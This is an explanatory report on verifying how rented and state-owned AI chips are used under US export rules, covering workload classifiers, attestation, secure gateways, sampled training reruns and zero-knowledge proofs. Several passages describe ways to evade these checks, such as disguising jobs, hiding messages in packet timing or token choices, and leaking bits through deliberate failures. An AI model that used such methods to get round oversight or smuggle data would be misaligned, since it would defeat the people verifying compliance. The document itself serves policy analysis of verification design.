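Using a finished model to write training data for a new one is even harder to recognize, because the chips really are serving a model and only the destination of the answers is unusual.

A classifier can also mislabel a cluster that runs more than one kind of job. A company might serve users on 1,000 chips during the day and train on 600 of the same chips at night. Averaging a whole day's readings would produce a blend that matches neither kind of job. The classifier needs separate readings from each server over short periods, which takes more data and reveals more about the customer's business.

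Operators also remove some signals for legitimate reasons. Sudden swings in a large cluster's power draw can strain the grid, so newer racks smooth them with energy stored in the power supplies, and some software keeps chips busy with useless arithmetic while they wait. An outside meter then no longer registers the dips that mark each training loop.

### What the experiments found

Ansari reports, citing earlier work by Heim and others, that classifiers trained on records such as the MIT Supercloud dataset identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten neural network architectures. The classifiers used the cluster's power consumption and network bandwidth, and the activity of each machine's arithmetic units and memory.

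The dataset, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2021, consists of monitoring logs from a research cluster with Nvidia V100 chips, two generations older than the H100. The cluster's users had no reason to disguise their jobs. The result is therefore decent evidence that an operator can sort honest customers' jobs on hardware it knows well. It is much weaker evidence for a cluster of Blackwell chips that mixes reinforcement learning with serving, where an operator would at least need to retrain the classifier on newer, labelled jobs.

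A RAND analysis cited by Ansari proposes another measurement that might help, the share of a chip's instructions that are multiply-accumulate operations. Each such operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which is most of what a neural network does. Some simulations also perform many of these operations, so this signal works best alongside others.

Ansari writes that power draw alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling, and that no published study has measured the false-alarm rate of a power-based test. Classification also becomes less accurate when a developer spreads a training run over several providers, because each provider sees only part of the pattern.

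As of April 2026, according to Ansari, nobody had systematically tested these classifiers against users who disguise one kind of job as another. Ansari still rates a version that could withstand such users as "near-term", which in that taxonomy means it needs engineering but no fundamental research. This seems optimistic, because a tenant needs only one disguise that the classifier's designer didn't anticipate, and may be able to practice it on its own machines. Scher and Thiergart, who consider cheating by governments, think that classifying jobs from signals such as power consumption would probably be difficult.

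Disguise does have a price. A tenant that adds useless work or slows its chips to imitate another job's rhythm loses computing time. If the disguise cost 30% of the cluster's speed, a four-month training run would take

4 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 5.7 months.

A company that can choose among providers might find this too expensive, but one with no lawful access to such chips might gladly pay.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that a verifier could do better with temporary access to the customer's code, which would let it watch known jobs run on the actual machines and use their signals as correctly labelled examples. An operator could similarly record a new tenant's declared work for a few weeks and then look for changes. This would help detect a tenant that later switches to other work, but not one that runs a disguised job from the first day.

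### Making some kinds of work impractical

Scher and Thiergart think a more promising method is to limit the network so that a cluster can serve text but can't efficiently join a large training run. They describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow connection to everything else.

Suppose that the group writes 200,000 tokens per second and each token takes four bytes. The answers then need only 0.8 megabytes per second. An operator could allow ten times as much, 8 megabytes per second, for questions and other overhead. If the group tried to send a full set of 16-bit corrections for a 70-billion-parameter model, the transfer would take

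140,000 megabytes ÷ 8 megabytes per second = 17,500 seconds,

or almost five hours, while ordinary training needs an exchange in every loop. An inspector could check the cables and switches without reading any code, and Scher and Thiergart believe the method would need only minor changes to existing technology.

Low-communication training has weakened this method. The compressed updates in *Covenant-72B* were about 2 gigabytes, which the group could send in a little over four minutes. Receiving updates from many other groups would take longer, but the *Covenant-72B* participants exchanged them only once every 30 steps. A bandwidth limit would still slow a covert training run, but might no longer stop it. The 128 chips could also still train a small model by themselves, or generate attempts for reinforcement learning using parameters that are a few hours old.

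O'Gara and colleagues propose a more elaborate approach in which chips encrypt the data they send each other. The hardware could then confirm which chips belong to a cluster and, if the law allowed, limit how many could be connected. They warn that such mechanisms must not leak trade secrets and would have to work with many network designs.

### One correct flag in six

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when few tenants break the rules. Suppose that 1,000 tenants rent large clusters and 10 of them break a rule. A test gives the right answer for 95% of the violators and for 95% of the others. It flags

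10 × 0.95 = 9.5 violators

and

990 × 0.05 = 49.5 lawful tenants.

Only 9.5 of the 59 flags are correct, or about one in six. If the test were right 99% of the time in both groups, half the flags would be correct. If one tenant in 1,000 broke the rule, about one in 54 of the 95% test's flags would be correct.

An operator shouldn't cut off a tenant on such evidence, but the test can still save an auditor a lot of work. At an illustrative $50,000 per full usage audit, auditing all 1,000 tenants would cost $50 million, or $5 million per violator. Auditing only the 59 flagged tenants would cost about $3 million, or roughly $310,000 per violator found.

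A second test could raise the share of correct flags before anyone pays for an audit. If it were also 95% accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 9 violators and 2.5 lawful tenants would fail both, so nearly four in five flags would be correct. But two tests of the same power readings tend to make the same mistakes. If a climate laboratory's work resembles training one day, it will probably resemble training the next. The customer file is a better second source, since it can show that the tenant is a weather service with a government contract.

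The example also assumes that violators' jobs resemble those used to train the classifier. If half the violators escaped detection by disguising their jobs, the test would flag 5 violators along with the same 49.5 lawful tenants. About one flag in eleven would be correct, and the violators the test missed would probably be the most careful ones.

### The exclusion for recommender systems

The Bureau of Industry and Security's remote access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts commercial recommender systems because they "do not pose the same national security threat" as other uses. The definition, quoted by Holland & Knight, covers "SI tools" (SI, for "Super Intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI) that are "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for choosing which commercial goods, services or content people see, and in what order.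 The tools must make these selections based on "user behavior, transaction history, or item attributes". WilmerHale add that the definition excludes any system designed or used to generate new content.

To rely on the exclusion, the exporter must file an online report with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) containing the information listed in section 744.24(b)(2) of the export regulations. BIS posts filing instructions on its website and warns that they may change. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the licence requirement also covers later changes of use. It would therefore apply again if a tenant that ranked videos in January started training a language model in June, though enforcing it would depend on someone detecting the change.

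The exporter is poorly placed to notice, because it may be a server maker that has never dealt with the tenant. The operator is closer to the tenant, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need more information about how customers use their capacity than existing contracts entitle them to get.

Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, said on ChinaTalk's podcast that a broad reading of the exclusion could make it "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". ChinaTalk considers it one of the main ways the rule could stop much less rented capacity than its text suggests. ByteDance, for example, has a genuine need for the exclusion because its short-video apps depend on recommender systems, but it also develops language models on rented chips in Southeast Asia.

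Imagine a company like this that rents 20,000 H100s in Johor and declares that all of them rank videos. They amount to about 317 million TPP, 26 times the limit. If the company moves 1,000 of them to training a language model, those chips alone have 15.8 million TPP and need a licence. Suppose that the ranking chips draw 60% of their maximum power and the training chips draw 90%. The power draw of all 20,000 then rises by

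(1,000 × 0.30) ÷ (20,000 × 0.60) = 2.5%,

which an ordinary busy evening could hide. Meters on each server would make the change much clearer, as would switches that recorded a new pattern of heavy traffic among the 1,000 chips.

The operator could also examine the data a workload sends out of the data center. A list of 50 recommended videos, with an eight-byte identifier for each, takes 400 bytes and has to arrive almost at once. A written answer of 500 tokens is around 2,000 bytes and usually takes several seconds to produce, and a generated video is much larger. If a workload described as a recommender sends out long, slow streams of data, the operator has reason to ask questions, even if encryption hides the content.

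Short answers don't rule out content generation, however. A tool that writes one-line advertisements sends even less data than the list of videos. Training sends out almost nothing until the end. If the company's cluster answers a million ranking requests per second, it sends 400 megabytes per second, so a finished model of 140 gigabytes equals less than six minutes of that traffic.

Newer recommender designs make the signals less distinct. Some companies now build recommenders from transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. Such a system can predict the next video from a user's viewing history the way a language model predicts the next word from the words before it. It may well count as a recommender under the rule, since it selects a video that already exists, but its arithmetic and traffic can closely resemble those of a language model. Recommenders also need regular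 training on new data, so heavy traffic between chips at night isn't by itself evidence of a violation.

Limiting the network would be awkward here because a group of 128 H100s has about 10 terabytes of memory, which is enough for the 5.1-terabyte table but not for the largest tables. To accommodate those, BIS would have to allow bigger groups or faster connections, and either would make training easier.

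The law firms' summaries also leave open how the exclusion applies to a site that runs both recommenders and other work. Holland & Knight describes it as covering computing that the data center provides exclusively for recommenders. On that reading, a company could have 20,000 exempt chips and run a chatbot on another 700 without a licence, because the 700 are below the limit. WilmerHale describes the exclusion as applying when the data center provides computing power only for a recommender. On a strict reading, the chatbot would end the exemption for all 20,700 chips. The strict reading would be easier to verify, since evidence of any other work for the company would show that the exemption doesn't apply, but it would also penalize an honest company for a small side project.

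Outside signals could expose a company that declared a recommender but used most of its cluster to train a language model, but they can't establish that a cluster does nothing except rank content. "Exclusively" covers every chip for every hour, and "exclusively designed" concerns the software, which an operator can judge only by examining it. BIS could require tenants that use the exclusion to run their recommenders on separate servers with their own power meters and to allow unannounced inspections of the code. Neither the definition nor the law firms' accounts of the filing mentions such conditions.

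### The kind of job and its purpose

Suppose a perfect classifier identified the Singapore tenant's work as fine-tuning a language model. The tenant might be preparing the model to answer customers' complaints or to sort intercepted messages for an intelligence agency. If the model, hardware and amount of text were the same, the power, memory and network readings would be nearly identical, because the two jobs would differ only in what the text said and how people later used the model.

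BIS's reasons for the rule mostly concern what AI is used for. It fears that foreign governments will use advanced AI to develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. None of these uses has a recognizable pattern of power consumption. A simulation of air flowing over a wing can help design an airliner or a missile. Even full metering in Jakarta would not make it easier to confirm INF Tech's statement that it does no research with military applications.

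The recommender exclusion combines the two ideas because it requires a system to rank things and to do so commercially. The exclusion wouldn't cover a police force that used the same software to rank citizens by how suspicious their behavior seems, yet the chips would read memory in the same scattered pattern and return equally short lists. A commercial video app could also adjust its ranking to promote a government's propaganda, which is close to one of the uses BIS fears, without any change that an operator could measure.

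Regulators can partly get around this by restricting the kinds of job or amounts of computing that dangerous projects are likely to need. The 12 million TPP limit does this, but it inevitably restricts many harmless customers too. To learn a particular tenant's purpose, an investigator needs the tenant's data, its instructions to the model, or testimony from someone who works there.

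## Proving what ran without exposing code or data

Suppose the Singapore tenant is training a language model with 70 billion parameters on text it is free to use. The auditor can't simply take the tenant's word for this. The tenant could prove it by handing over its code, its data and the finished model, but few companies would agree to that. The finished model is a 140-gigabyte file, and anyone who copies it gets the benefit of the training without paying for it. The tenant will want to keep the file from both a foreign government's auditor and the operator, which may also serve one of the tenant's rivals.

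Both sides might accept a reliable answer to a narrow question, such as whether the run stayed below 10^25 operations or used only the declared text, if the auditor learns nothing else. Some methods get this answer from the tenant's own chips, which sign statements about the software they have loaded. Others check the work from outside, in case the tenant has tampered with its chips.

### Confidential computing and the operator

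Confidential computing runs a job in hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator can't read. On a server with an H100 GPU, the ordinary processor (CPU) keeps the tenant's virtual machine in encrypted memory, and the GPU blocks the operator's software from most of its controls and up to about 90% of its memory. Data is encrypted when it passes between the two, and the GPU's memory is wiped before another customer uses the GPU. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced this design together from patents, talks and their own experiments. Existing AI programs run unchanged, but encryption takes some time, so jobs that constantly move data between the CPU and GPU probably slow down the most.

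Hardware that keeps the operator out of protected memory can also sign a statement about what it has loaded, which helps a verifier. But it also makes verification harder, because rules on remote access depend on operators to watch their tenants, and an operator can't read code or files in protected memory even if its contract entitles it to. The operator still has the allocation log, the power readings and the volume of network traffic. It can also switch the machine off, because the design protects secrecy, not availability.

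A tenant that turns on confidential mode and doesn't send anyone a signed report is harder to check than an ordinary tenant. An operator could allow confidential mode only for virtual machines that contain an approved reporting program.

### Remote attestation, step by step

The signed statement is called a remote attestation. On an H100 it takes five steps:

1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip. Only a security processor inside the chip can use it. (A location check can rely on the same kind of key.)
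2. When the chip starts, it checks that each piece of its built-in software, or firmware, carries Nvidia's signature.
3. The chip measures the firmware by computing a hash of it, and records its security settings, including whether confidential mode is on. The CPU separately measures the software that starts in the tenant's virtual machine.
4. The verifier sends a new random number. The chip puts this number in a report with its identity, measurements and settings, and signs the report with a key derived from the factory key.
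5. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, and compares the measurements with approved values.

The results in Nvidia's *GPU Claims* show whether the measurement check succeeded and include a field for revoked certificates. Revocation matters because old firmware can have a valid signature and still contain a known flaw. Intel describes separate verifiers for its CPU and an Nvidia GPU in the same server. Nvidia's verifier compares the GPU's report with reference values that Nvidia itself stores.

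If all the checks succeed, the verifier knows which firmware started on which genuine chip and, from the CPU's report, which software started in the virtual machine. NVIDIA describes GPU attestation more narrowly, as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. Nobody publishes an approved hash for the Singapore tenant's training program, so an auditor, or a reviewer the auditor trusts, would have to read the program once and record its hash.

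This could help with the exclusion for recommender systems in the remote access rule. A company with 20,000 H100s in Johor could show an auditor its video-ranking program, and every virtual machine could then prove that it had started only that program. The program would have to block logins and additional code, because the measurement covers only what was started, not code loaded later. The model's parameters are harder to approve, because their hash changes whenever the recommender retrains, which could be every night. A general-purpose training program is a bigger problem, because it can train almost any model on any data without its hash changing.

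Attestation also doesn't show who benefits from a job. A front company's virtual machine produces the same report as an honest company's, and the report doesn't show who reads the output. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a job that looks for weaknesses in a computer system. The chip can't detect whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

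Today, customers mostly use attestation to check their cloud provider. Alibaba Cloud, for example, describes how a customer's application can request the GPU's report and compare it with reference values. The hardware could send the same report to a regulator, but the tenant would have to arrange that or the law would have to require it. The report is also trustworthy only if the key that signs it stays secret, and researchers have shown physical attacks that defeat some kinds of protected hardware.

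### Parts of a chip and whole clusters

The report that Gu and colleagues describe covers a whole GPU. If seven tenants shared an H100 through Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU and each could request this report, all seven reports would have the same chip identity. An auditor could count identities to avoid mistaking the seven reports for seven chips, but couldn't tell which tenant had which part of the GPU. To show that, the chip's firmware would have to sign a record linking each part to a particular virtual machine.

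Time sharing is even harder to combine with this kind of protection. When jobs take turns on a chip every few milliseconds, the chip would have to wipe its memory at every turn to keep the tenants apart. Overwriting an H100's 80 gigabytes takes at least 24 milliseconds at the memory's full speed.

Verifying a large training run requires attestation that covers many chips at once. In mid-2025, Nvidia had disabled confidential computing across multiple GPUs in its current release for Hopper chips. It has since extended attestation to other parts of a cluster, and Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers network cards and the switches that link GPUs. An auditor of the Singapore tenant would still need reports from 700 GPUs, about 88 servers and all the network equipment between them, plus evidence that they worked on the same job. Ansari concluded that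 workload attestation for AI chips still needed research before regulators could rely on it, partly because of the multi-GPU limit, for which the paper relied on a 2025 source.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves

A verifier that doesn't trust the tenant's chips can instead monitor the data entering and leaving the cluster. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a "Secure Gateway Device" that would handle all traffic between a cluster and the outside world. They assume that the verifier and the party running the cluster (the "prover") may be rival states, so their design doesn't require either to trust the other's electronics.

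The gateway hashes the contents of each group of packets (the small units of data that networks carry) and sends the verifier only the hashes. The prover keeps the contents and must produce them if the verifier later asks. An optical splitter, a piece of glass that copies the light in a fibre, gives the prover its own copy of everything the verifier receives, so the prover can confirm that only hashes leave.

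The gateway also has to stop the prover from hiding messages in ordinary-looking traffic. It releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't encode a message, and it overwrites parts of the packet labels with random numbers. If one side chose these numbers alone, it could hide a message in them, so each side commits to a secret number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

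The gateway can't stop someone from running a secret job inside the cluster. It only makes it hard to get the results out, and it works only if the prover has no other way to send them, such as a hidden radio. Some information can also leak through the answers of a language model, because the model often has several acceptable next words and the prover can choose among them to spell out a message. If the verifier reruns the answers but tolerates small differences, about 0.1 bits can still leak per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 GPUs writing 2,000 tokens per second each could leak

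200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate, the Singapore tenant's 700 chips could leak 140,000 bits per second, so its 140-gigabyte model would take about three months. A secret job with a short result, such as a description of one software flaw, would need only seconds.

Nobody has built the gateway yet. The proposal's software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues point out that engineers have already built fast devices for most of the gateway's separate tasks. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

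### Following a training job from commitment to verdict

A hash shows only that the prover hasn't changed its records. To find out whether the records are true, the verifier has to repeat some of the work. Scher and Thiergart thought it would be hard to set up a data center that both sides trust for this. To get around the problem, Cankaya's working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes an isolated room inside the prover's data center. The room would hold at least three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Every cluster would get the same inputs, and no result could leave the room unless their outputs matched.

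The draft follows a single request to a finished model through this system. A training job needs some changes, which the Singapore tenant can illustrate. Suppose it trains its 70-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. This takes

6 × 70 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP,

or about 17.5 days on 700 H100s at 40% of peak speed. If each training loop covers 4 million tokens, the run has 250,000 loops of about six seconds.

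1. Before the run, the tenant gives the verifier hashes of its code, its settings, its starting parameters and its text, in the order in which the model will read it.
2. After every 500 loops, or about 50 minutes, the cluster saves a snapshot to storage outside the monitored area. The snapshot contains everything needed to resume training and takes up about 1 terabyte. A network tap hashes it on the way out.
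3. The tenant and the verifier both store the hashes and note when they arrived. The tenant keeps the snapshots and the text.
4. After the run, the verifier picks 30 of the 500 intervals between snapshots at random.
5. For each interval, the tenant brings the opening snapshot, the text and the settings into the room. Each party's machines check them against the earlier hashes.
6. Each party's machines repeat the 500 loops and compare the result with the hash of the closing snapshot.
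7. The machines run any other checks the parties have agreed on, such as whether the text contains forbidden material or how many operations the run took.
8. The three clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, the room releases a pass or the hashes of the intervals that failed.

Suppose that the tenant secretly used other text in 10% of the intervals. A rerun with the declared text would then end in a different snapshot. The chance that at least one of these intervals is in the sample is

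1 − 0.90^30 ≈ 96%.

If only 1% of the intervals were false, the chance of catching one would fall to about one in four. The tenant can't adjust its records after learning which intervals the verifier picked, because it has already committed to all of them.

The check can also end early. If the tenant can't produce a snapshot that matches its hash, the tenant fails. If a rerun gives a different result, the tenant may have lied or something may have broken, so somebody has to investigate. If the three clusters disagree, no verdict leaves the room and somebody has to investigate why they disagree.

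The reruns need powerful AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to inspect fully. Cankaya therefore proposes that each party use a very simple device to control its chips. This device gives the chips the inputs but not the tenant's claimed result, so a chip that someone has tampered with can't just repeat that result.

In this example, 30 intervals are 6% of the run. Three parties repeat them, so the checks use 18% as much computing as the training did. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Saving a snapshot every 50 loops would shorten the intervals, so checking 30 of them would use only 1.8% as much computing as the training and still have a 96% chance of catching a tenant that falsified 10% of the intervals. The tenant would have to store 5,000 snapshots, or about 5 petabytes.

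Engineers have already built parts of such a system, such as the network taps that record traffic for stock exchanges and lawful wiretaps. The isolated room exists only as a design, and Cankaya published the draft partly to invite corrections. Ansari also rates the replay of saved training snapshots as needing research, because the protocols are at an early stage and nobody has shown that an efficient version is secure against cheating.

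The 30 reruns would not detect a second job that the tenant never declared. To find one, an auditor would have to account for all the site's chip-hours. Cankaya suggests another test, in which the verifier fills a machine's free memory with random data and asks for pieces of it at short notice. A machine that answers correctly and quickly enough has no room for a hidden model. Filling the fast memory of a few hundred chips would interrupt their work for tens of minutes, and experiments with this method have only begun.

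### When an honest rerun gives a different answer

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In a common 16-bit format, the next number after 2,048 is 2,050. A chip that adds 1 to 2,048 rounds the answer back to 2,048, and adding another 1 gives 2,048 again. If the chip adds the two 1s first and then adds their sum to 2,048, it gets 2,050.

A GPU splits long sums among thousands of arithmetic units, and how it splits them depends on the chip model, the software and how much work it processes at once. Two runs of the same job can therefore differ in their last digits. In training, each loop starts from the result of the one before, so small differences can grow. Comparing hashes makes this worse, because a hash changes completely when a single digit does, so an honest tenant in the example above could fail all 30 checks.

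The verifier could accept reruns that match closely enough, but a tenant could use that tolerance to hide something, as with the 0.1 bits per token that can leak through a model's answers. The other approach is to make reruns exact, which Cankaya argues wouldn't slow the prover's work much. The prover has to avoid calculations whose order depends on which chip finishes first, and record the chip model, exact parameters, software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and the batch size (how much the chips processed together).

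With these records, a different type of computer can imitate the original rounding. Cankaya did this for a 4-billion-parameter model that was answering requests, using software not yet designed for speed. Cankaya and colleagues add that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that lets a leading model's computations be repeated exactly, reportedly with little loss of speed. In a training run on 700 chips, more sums must be repeated in their original order, including those that combine corrections from different servers.

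Even with exact reruns, a mismatch can come from a hardware error instead of cheating. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, and a faulty chip can give a wrong answer. If the verifier treats every mismatch as cheating, the agreement may collapse over a broken part, but if it excuses them all, a cheater can blame the hardware. Cankaya proposes that the parties measure the normal error rate in tests and agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches.

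### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for an isolated room. It is a mathematical proof that a calculation gave a certain result, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the secret numbers used in the calculation. The tenant could prove that a model whose hash it had published produced a certain answer, without revealing the model's parameters. With most current systems, the tenant would still have to reveal the model's architecture, such as the number of layers.

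The difficulty is the amount of computing. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100, the chip before the H100, to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. At 40% of the A100's peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, the model itself needs

(2 × 13 × 10^9 × 2,048) ÷ (0.40 × 312 × 10^12) ≈ 0.43 seconds,

so the proof takes nearly 1,900 times as long as the work.

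Such proofs may still be practical for checking a random sample of requests. One A100 can produce about 108 a day. If all of them succeed, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 2.7% of that day's requests broke the rules. With 100 chips, the figure falls to 0.028%. As with random return requests, the total number of requests hardly affects this figure, so 100 chips would be enough to reach it even for a fleet of 200,000 GPUs.

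Training is much further out of reach. One loop of the Singapore tenant's run has about 1,950 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Cankaya reports that zkLLM's cost grows roughly with the square root of the model's size, so each sequence would take about 1,860 seconds for a 70-billion-parameter model. Proving the predictions in a single loop would then take one A100

1,950 × 1,860 seconds ≈ 42 days,

and the predictions are only about a third of the loop's arithmetic. The loop itself took six seconds on 700 H100s.

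These proofs also work with whole numbers, while AI chips round fractions in the ways described above. A proof can in principle reproduce that rounding, but nobody has shown how to do it with a reasonable amount of computation. Cankaya therefore treats zero-knowledge proofs as a later replacement for the isolated room.

### Six layers of verification

If several verification methods work side by side, no single one has to catch every violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mostly by researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, uses the literature and 18 expert interviews to propose six layers of verification. Each layer, if complete, is supposed to be able to verify compliance by itself.

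| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Make chips keep trustworthy records of their work | Unsolved security problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Compare the data that chips exchange with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware near the chips |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Check that reruns of declared work add up to the site's total computing | Probably needs separate trusted clusters |
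| Whistleblower programs | Protect and reward employees who report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistencies in what employees say | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Hard for other countries to confirm |

The last three could start with little preparation because they need no new technology. According to the working paper, states could probably get around the three technical layers until research advances a good deal.

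The layers are also less independent than the number six suggests. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each layer has a 50% chance of catching a certain violation. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one of them catches it is

1 − 0.50^6 ≈ 98%.

But whistleblowing, interviews and informants all depend on someone who knows about the violation, so a government can weaken all three at once by limiting its secret project to a few loyal people. If the three count as a single layer, the chance of detection falls to 94%. That is still a strong deterrent, though the 50% for each technical layer assumes equipment that doesn't exist yet.

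The proposal is meant for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The Singapore tenant, with 700 chips for 17.5 days, would be well below that scale.

### Hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious version of the first layer is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. Petrie and colleagues propose putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler computer called a guarantee processor, which could monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip. These processors could combine their records across a cluster and sign a statement such as "this model took fewer than 10^25 operations to train", without revealing the exact figure. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

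A guarantee processor could also enforce rules. It might halt a training run above a certain size, or let a model run only on approved chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor could require a firmware update, for example every three months, and stop the chip if the owner didn't install it.

This goes well beyond the attestation on an H100, whose protections depend on nobody opening the chip's package and reading the connections inside, but it is much less mature. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect adequate physical security and good verification methods could take several years to develop. They propose starting with existing parts, such as a modified network card that acts as the guarantee processor for a whole server. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much a chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through a guarantee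 processor.

### Objections and replies

Each of these systems gives attackers a new target. The isolated room is the clearest case because it puts the verifier's computers next to the prover's models and customer data. Cankaya acknowledges that a leak of even a few bits from this room could matter. For example, the verifier's machines might fail deliberately, with each failure signalling one bit. The proposed defences are to make the room small enough to guard closely, let the prover see everything that leaves it, and limit the number of failures. These defences seem reasonable, but the prover would be risking its most valuable secrets on a design that nobody has tested.

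Cost is a smaller problem for large sites than for small ones. Cankaya thinks three server racks might be enough for the isolated room. At the price Indosat paid in Jakarta, about $3.1 million per rack, they would cost $9.4 million. That is about 9% of the price of Indosat's 32 racks, but it would be less than 1% of the price of the racks at a site ten times as large. Small operators might have to share a room, which would move customers' data out of the operators' own buildings. Attestation is cheaper because recent Nvidia chips already have it built in.

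However, attestation gives the chip maker a great deal of power. Nvidia installs the keys, signs the firmware and stores the values that its own service checks results against. It also earns its money from the companies that the reports describe. Outsiders can't easily check its work because most of the system is secret. Gu and colleagues couldn't even determine which of two security processors in the chip produces the report. A government that distrusts Nvidia, or suspects that the US government could give it orders, has little reason to accept Nvidia's signature as proof.

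Petrie and colleagues reply that guarantee processors should have open designs that every country can inspect, and that several major states should have to approve any enforceable rule. They add that a version that only verifies claims gives governments no new means of coercion. That holds only as long as the hardware can't enforce anything. If a chip stops working without a regular update, whoever signs the updates can shut down a data center in another country. The gateway and the isolated room avoid this problem because they can't switch anything off and don't rely on the chip maker's keys. But they require the prover to let foreign inspectors examine its cables and watch its building permanently.

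## Sovereign AI: verifying use in state-backed data centers

A foreign verifier that gets no answers from a private operator can ask the operator's government for help. Malaysia's trade ministry intervened in this way when it had data centers told not to host Megaspeed. If the government owns the operator or uses the machines itself, the verifier has to ask the government to disclose its own conduct.

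### What a state can do that a company can't

A company that locks out an auditor probably breaks a contract and risks its next delivery of chips. But a state can refuse the auditor a visa or declare the building a military site, and a local court is unlikely to overrule it. States can block some checks more easily than others. Avellar and Grunewald classify on-site inspections as "invasive" and audits of how much computing each customer gets as "relatively invasive", while a signal-delay check of a chip's location needs no access to the building. A government could therefore allow every location check and still refuse to let anyone verify who uses the chips.

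A state can also order an operator to withhold its records, and US penalties may not reach the people who obey. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but American prosecutors need a suspect extradited before trial. The United States has no extradition treaty with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or Saudi Arabia.

The state is sometimes itself a tenant of these data centers. In September 2026 Core42, an Emirati cloud company, and the UAE's Cyber Security Council agreed to develop a cloud for government work classified as Secret and Top Secret, according to The Datatech Times' *Core42 and UAE Cyber Security Council sign sovereign AI cloud MoU* (2026). No government is likely to show a foreign auditor the logs of such a system. Even a list of how many chips each agency uses would interest a foreign intelligence service.

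A state can also easily change what chips are used for after they arrive. Suppose a health ministry imports 5,000 H100s for medical research, and two years later the cabinet gives them to the army. The racks stay where they are, the state still owns them, and there is no new contract or invoice for an auditor to find. If the army's jobs are similar in size, the electricity meter won't reveal the change either, so the verifier would probably need an informant to detect it.

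### The licence requirement for the Emirates

These problems will arise on the largest scale at the UAE's AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which has a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that also owns Core42, is building the campus. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser.

The finished campus could power about 3.3 million H100s, assuming 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the cooling. The 12 million TPP limit in the remote access rule equals 758 H100s, or about one in every 4,400 chips on the campus. An audit that accounted for 99% of the campus's chip-hours would still leave the equivalent of 33,000 chips unexplained, which is 44 times the limit.

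BIS set out a licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE in July, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Holland & Knight, however, report the requirement as new in the November 2026 rule, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities.

US regulations at the time required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, but BIS enforced this only for certain groups of countries and for companies with a parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The UAE was in one of those groups because of concerns about missile technology. In July BIS moved it to Country Group A:5, which gets the most favorable treatment. This would normally have ended enforcement for the UAE, so BIS announced that it would keep requiring licences unless the final recipient and all end users were on a list of approved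 entities. The November rule repealed the worldwide requirement, which is probably why the UAE then needed its own clause.

| Approved in July 2026 | Limits |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the defense ministry and armed forces | Excludes state-owned corporations, contractors and grantees |
| G42 and Core42 | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No expiry date |

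Other companies can apply. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS considers the applicant's ability to comply and its record. In Malaysia, any buyer with an American parent is exempt if its supplier files monthly reports. In the UAE, an American parent isn't enough, but the July rule doesn't require a listed company's supplier to file these reports.

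Under the US rule extending favourable export treatment to the UAE, a listed company can in practice buy AI chips without a licence. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) criticizes press coverage that described military goods, satellites and AI hardware as becoming licence-free for the UAE. The firm reads the rule as widening access to licence exceptions while leaving the licensing requirements in place, which is a fair correction for most other goods and buyers.

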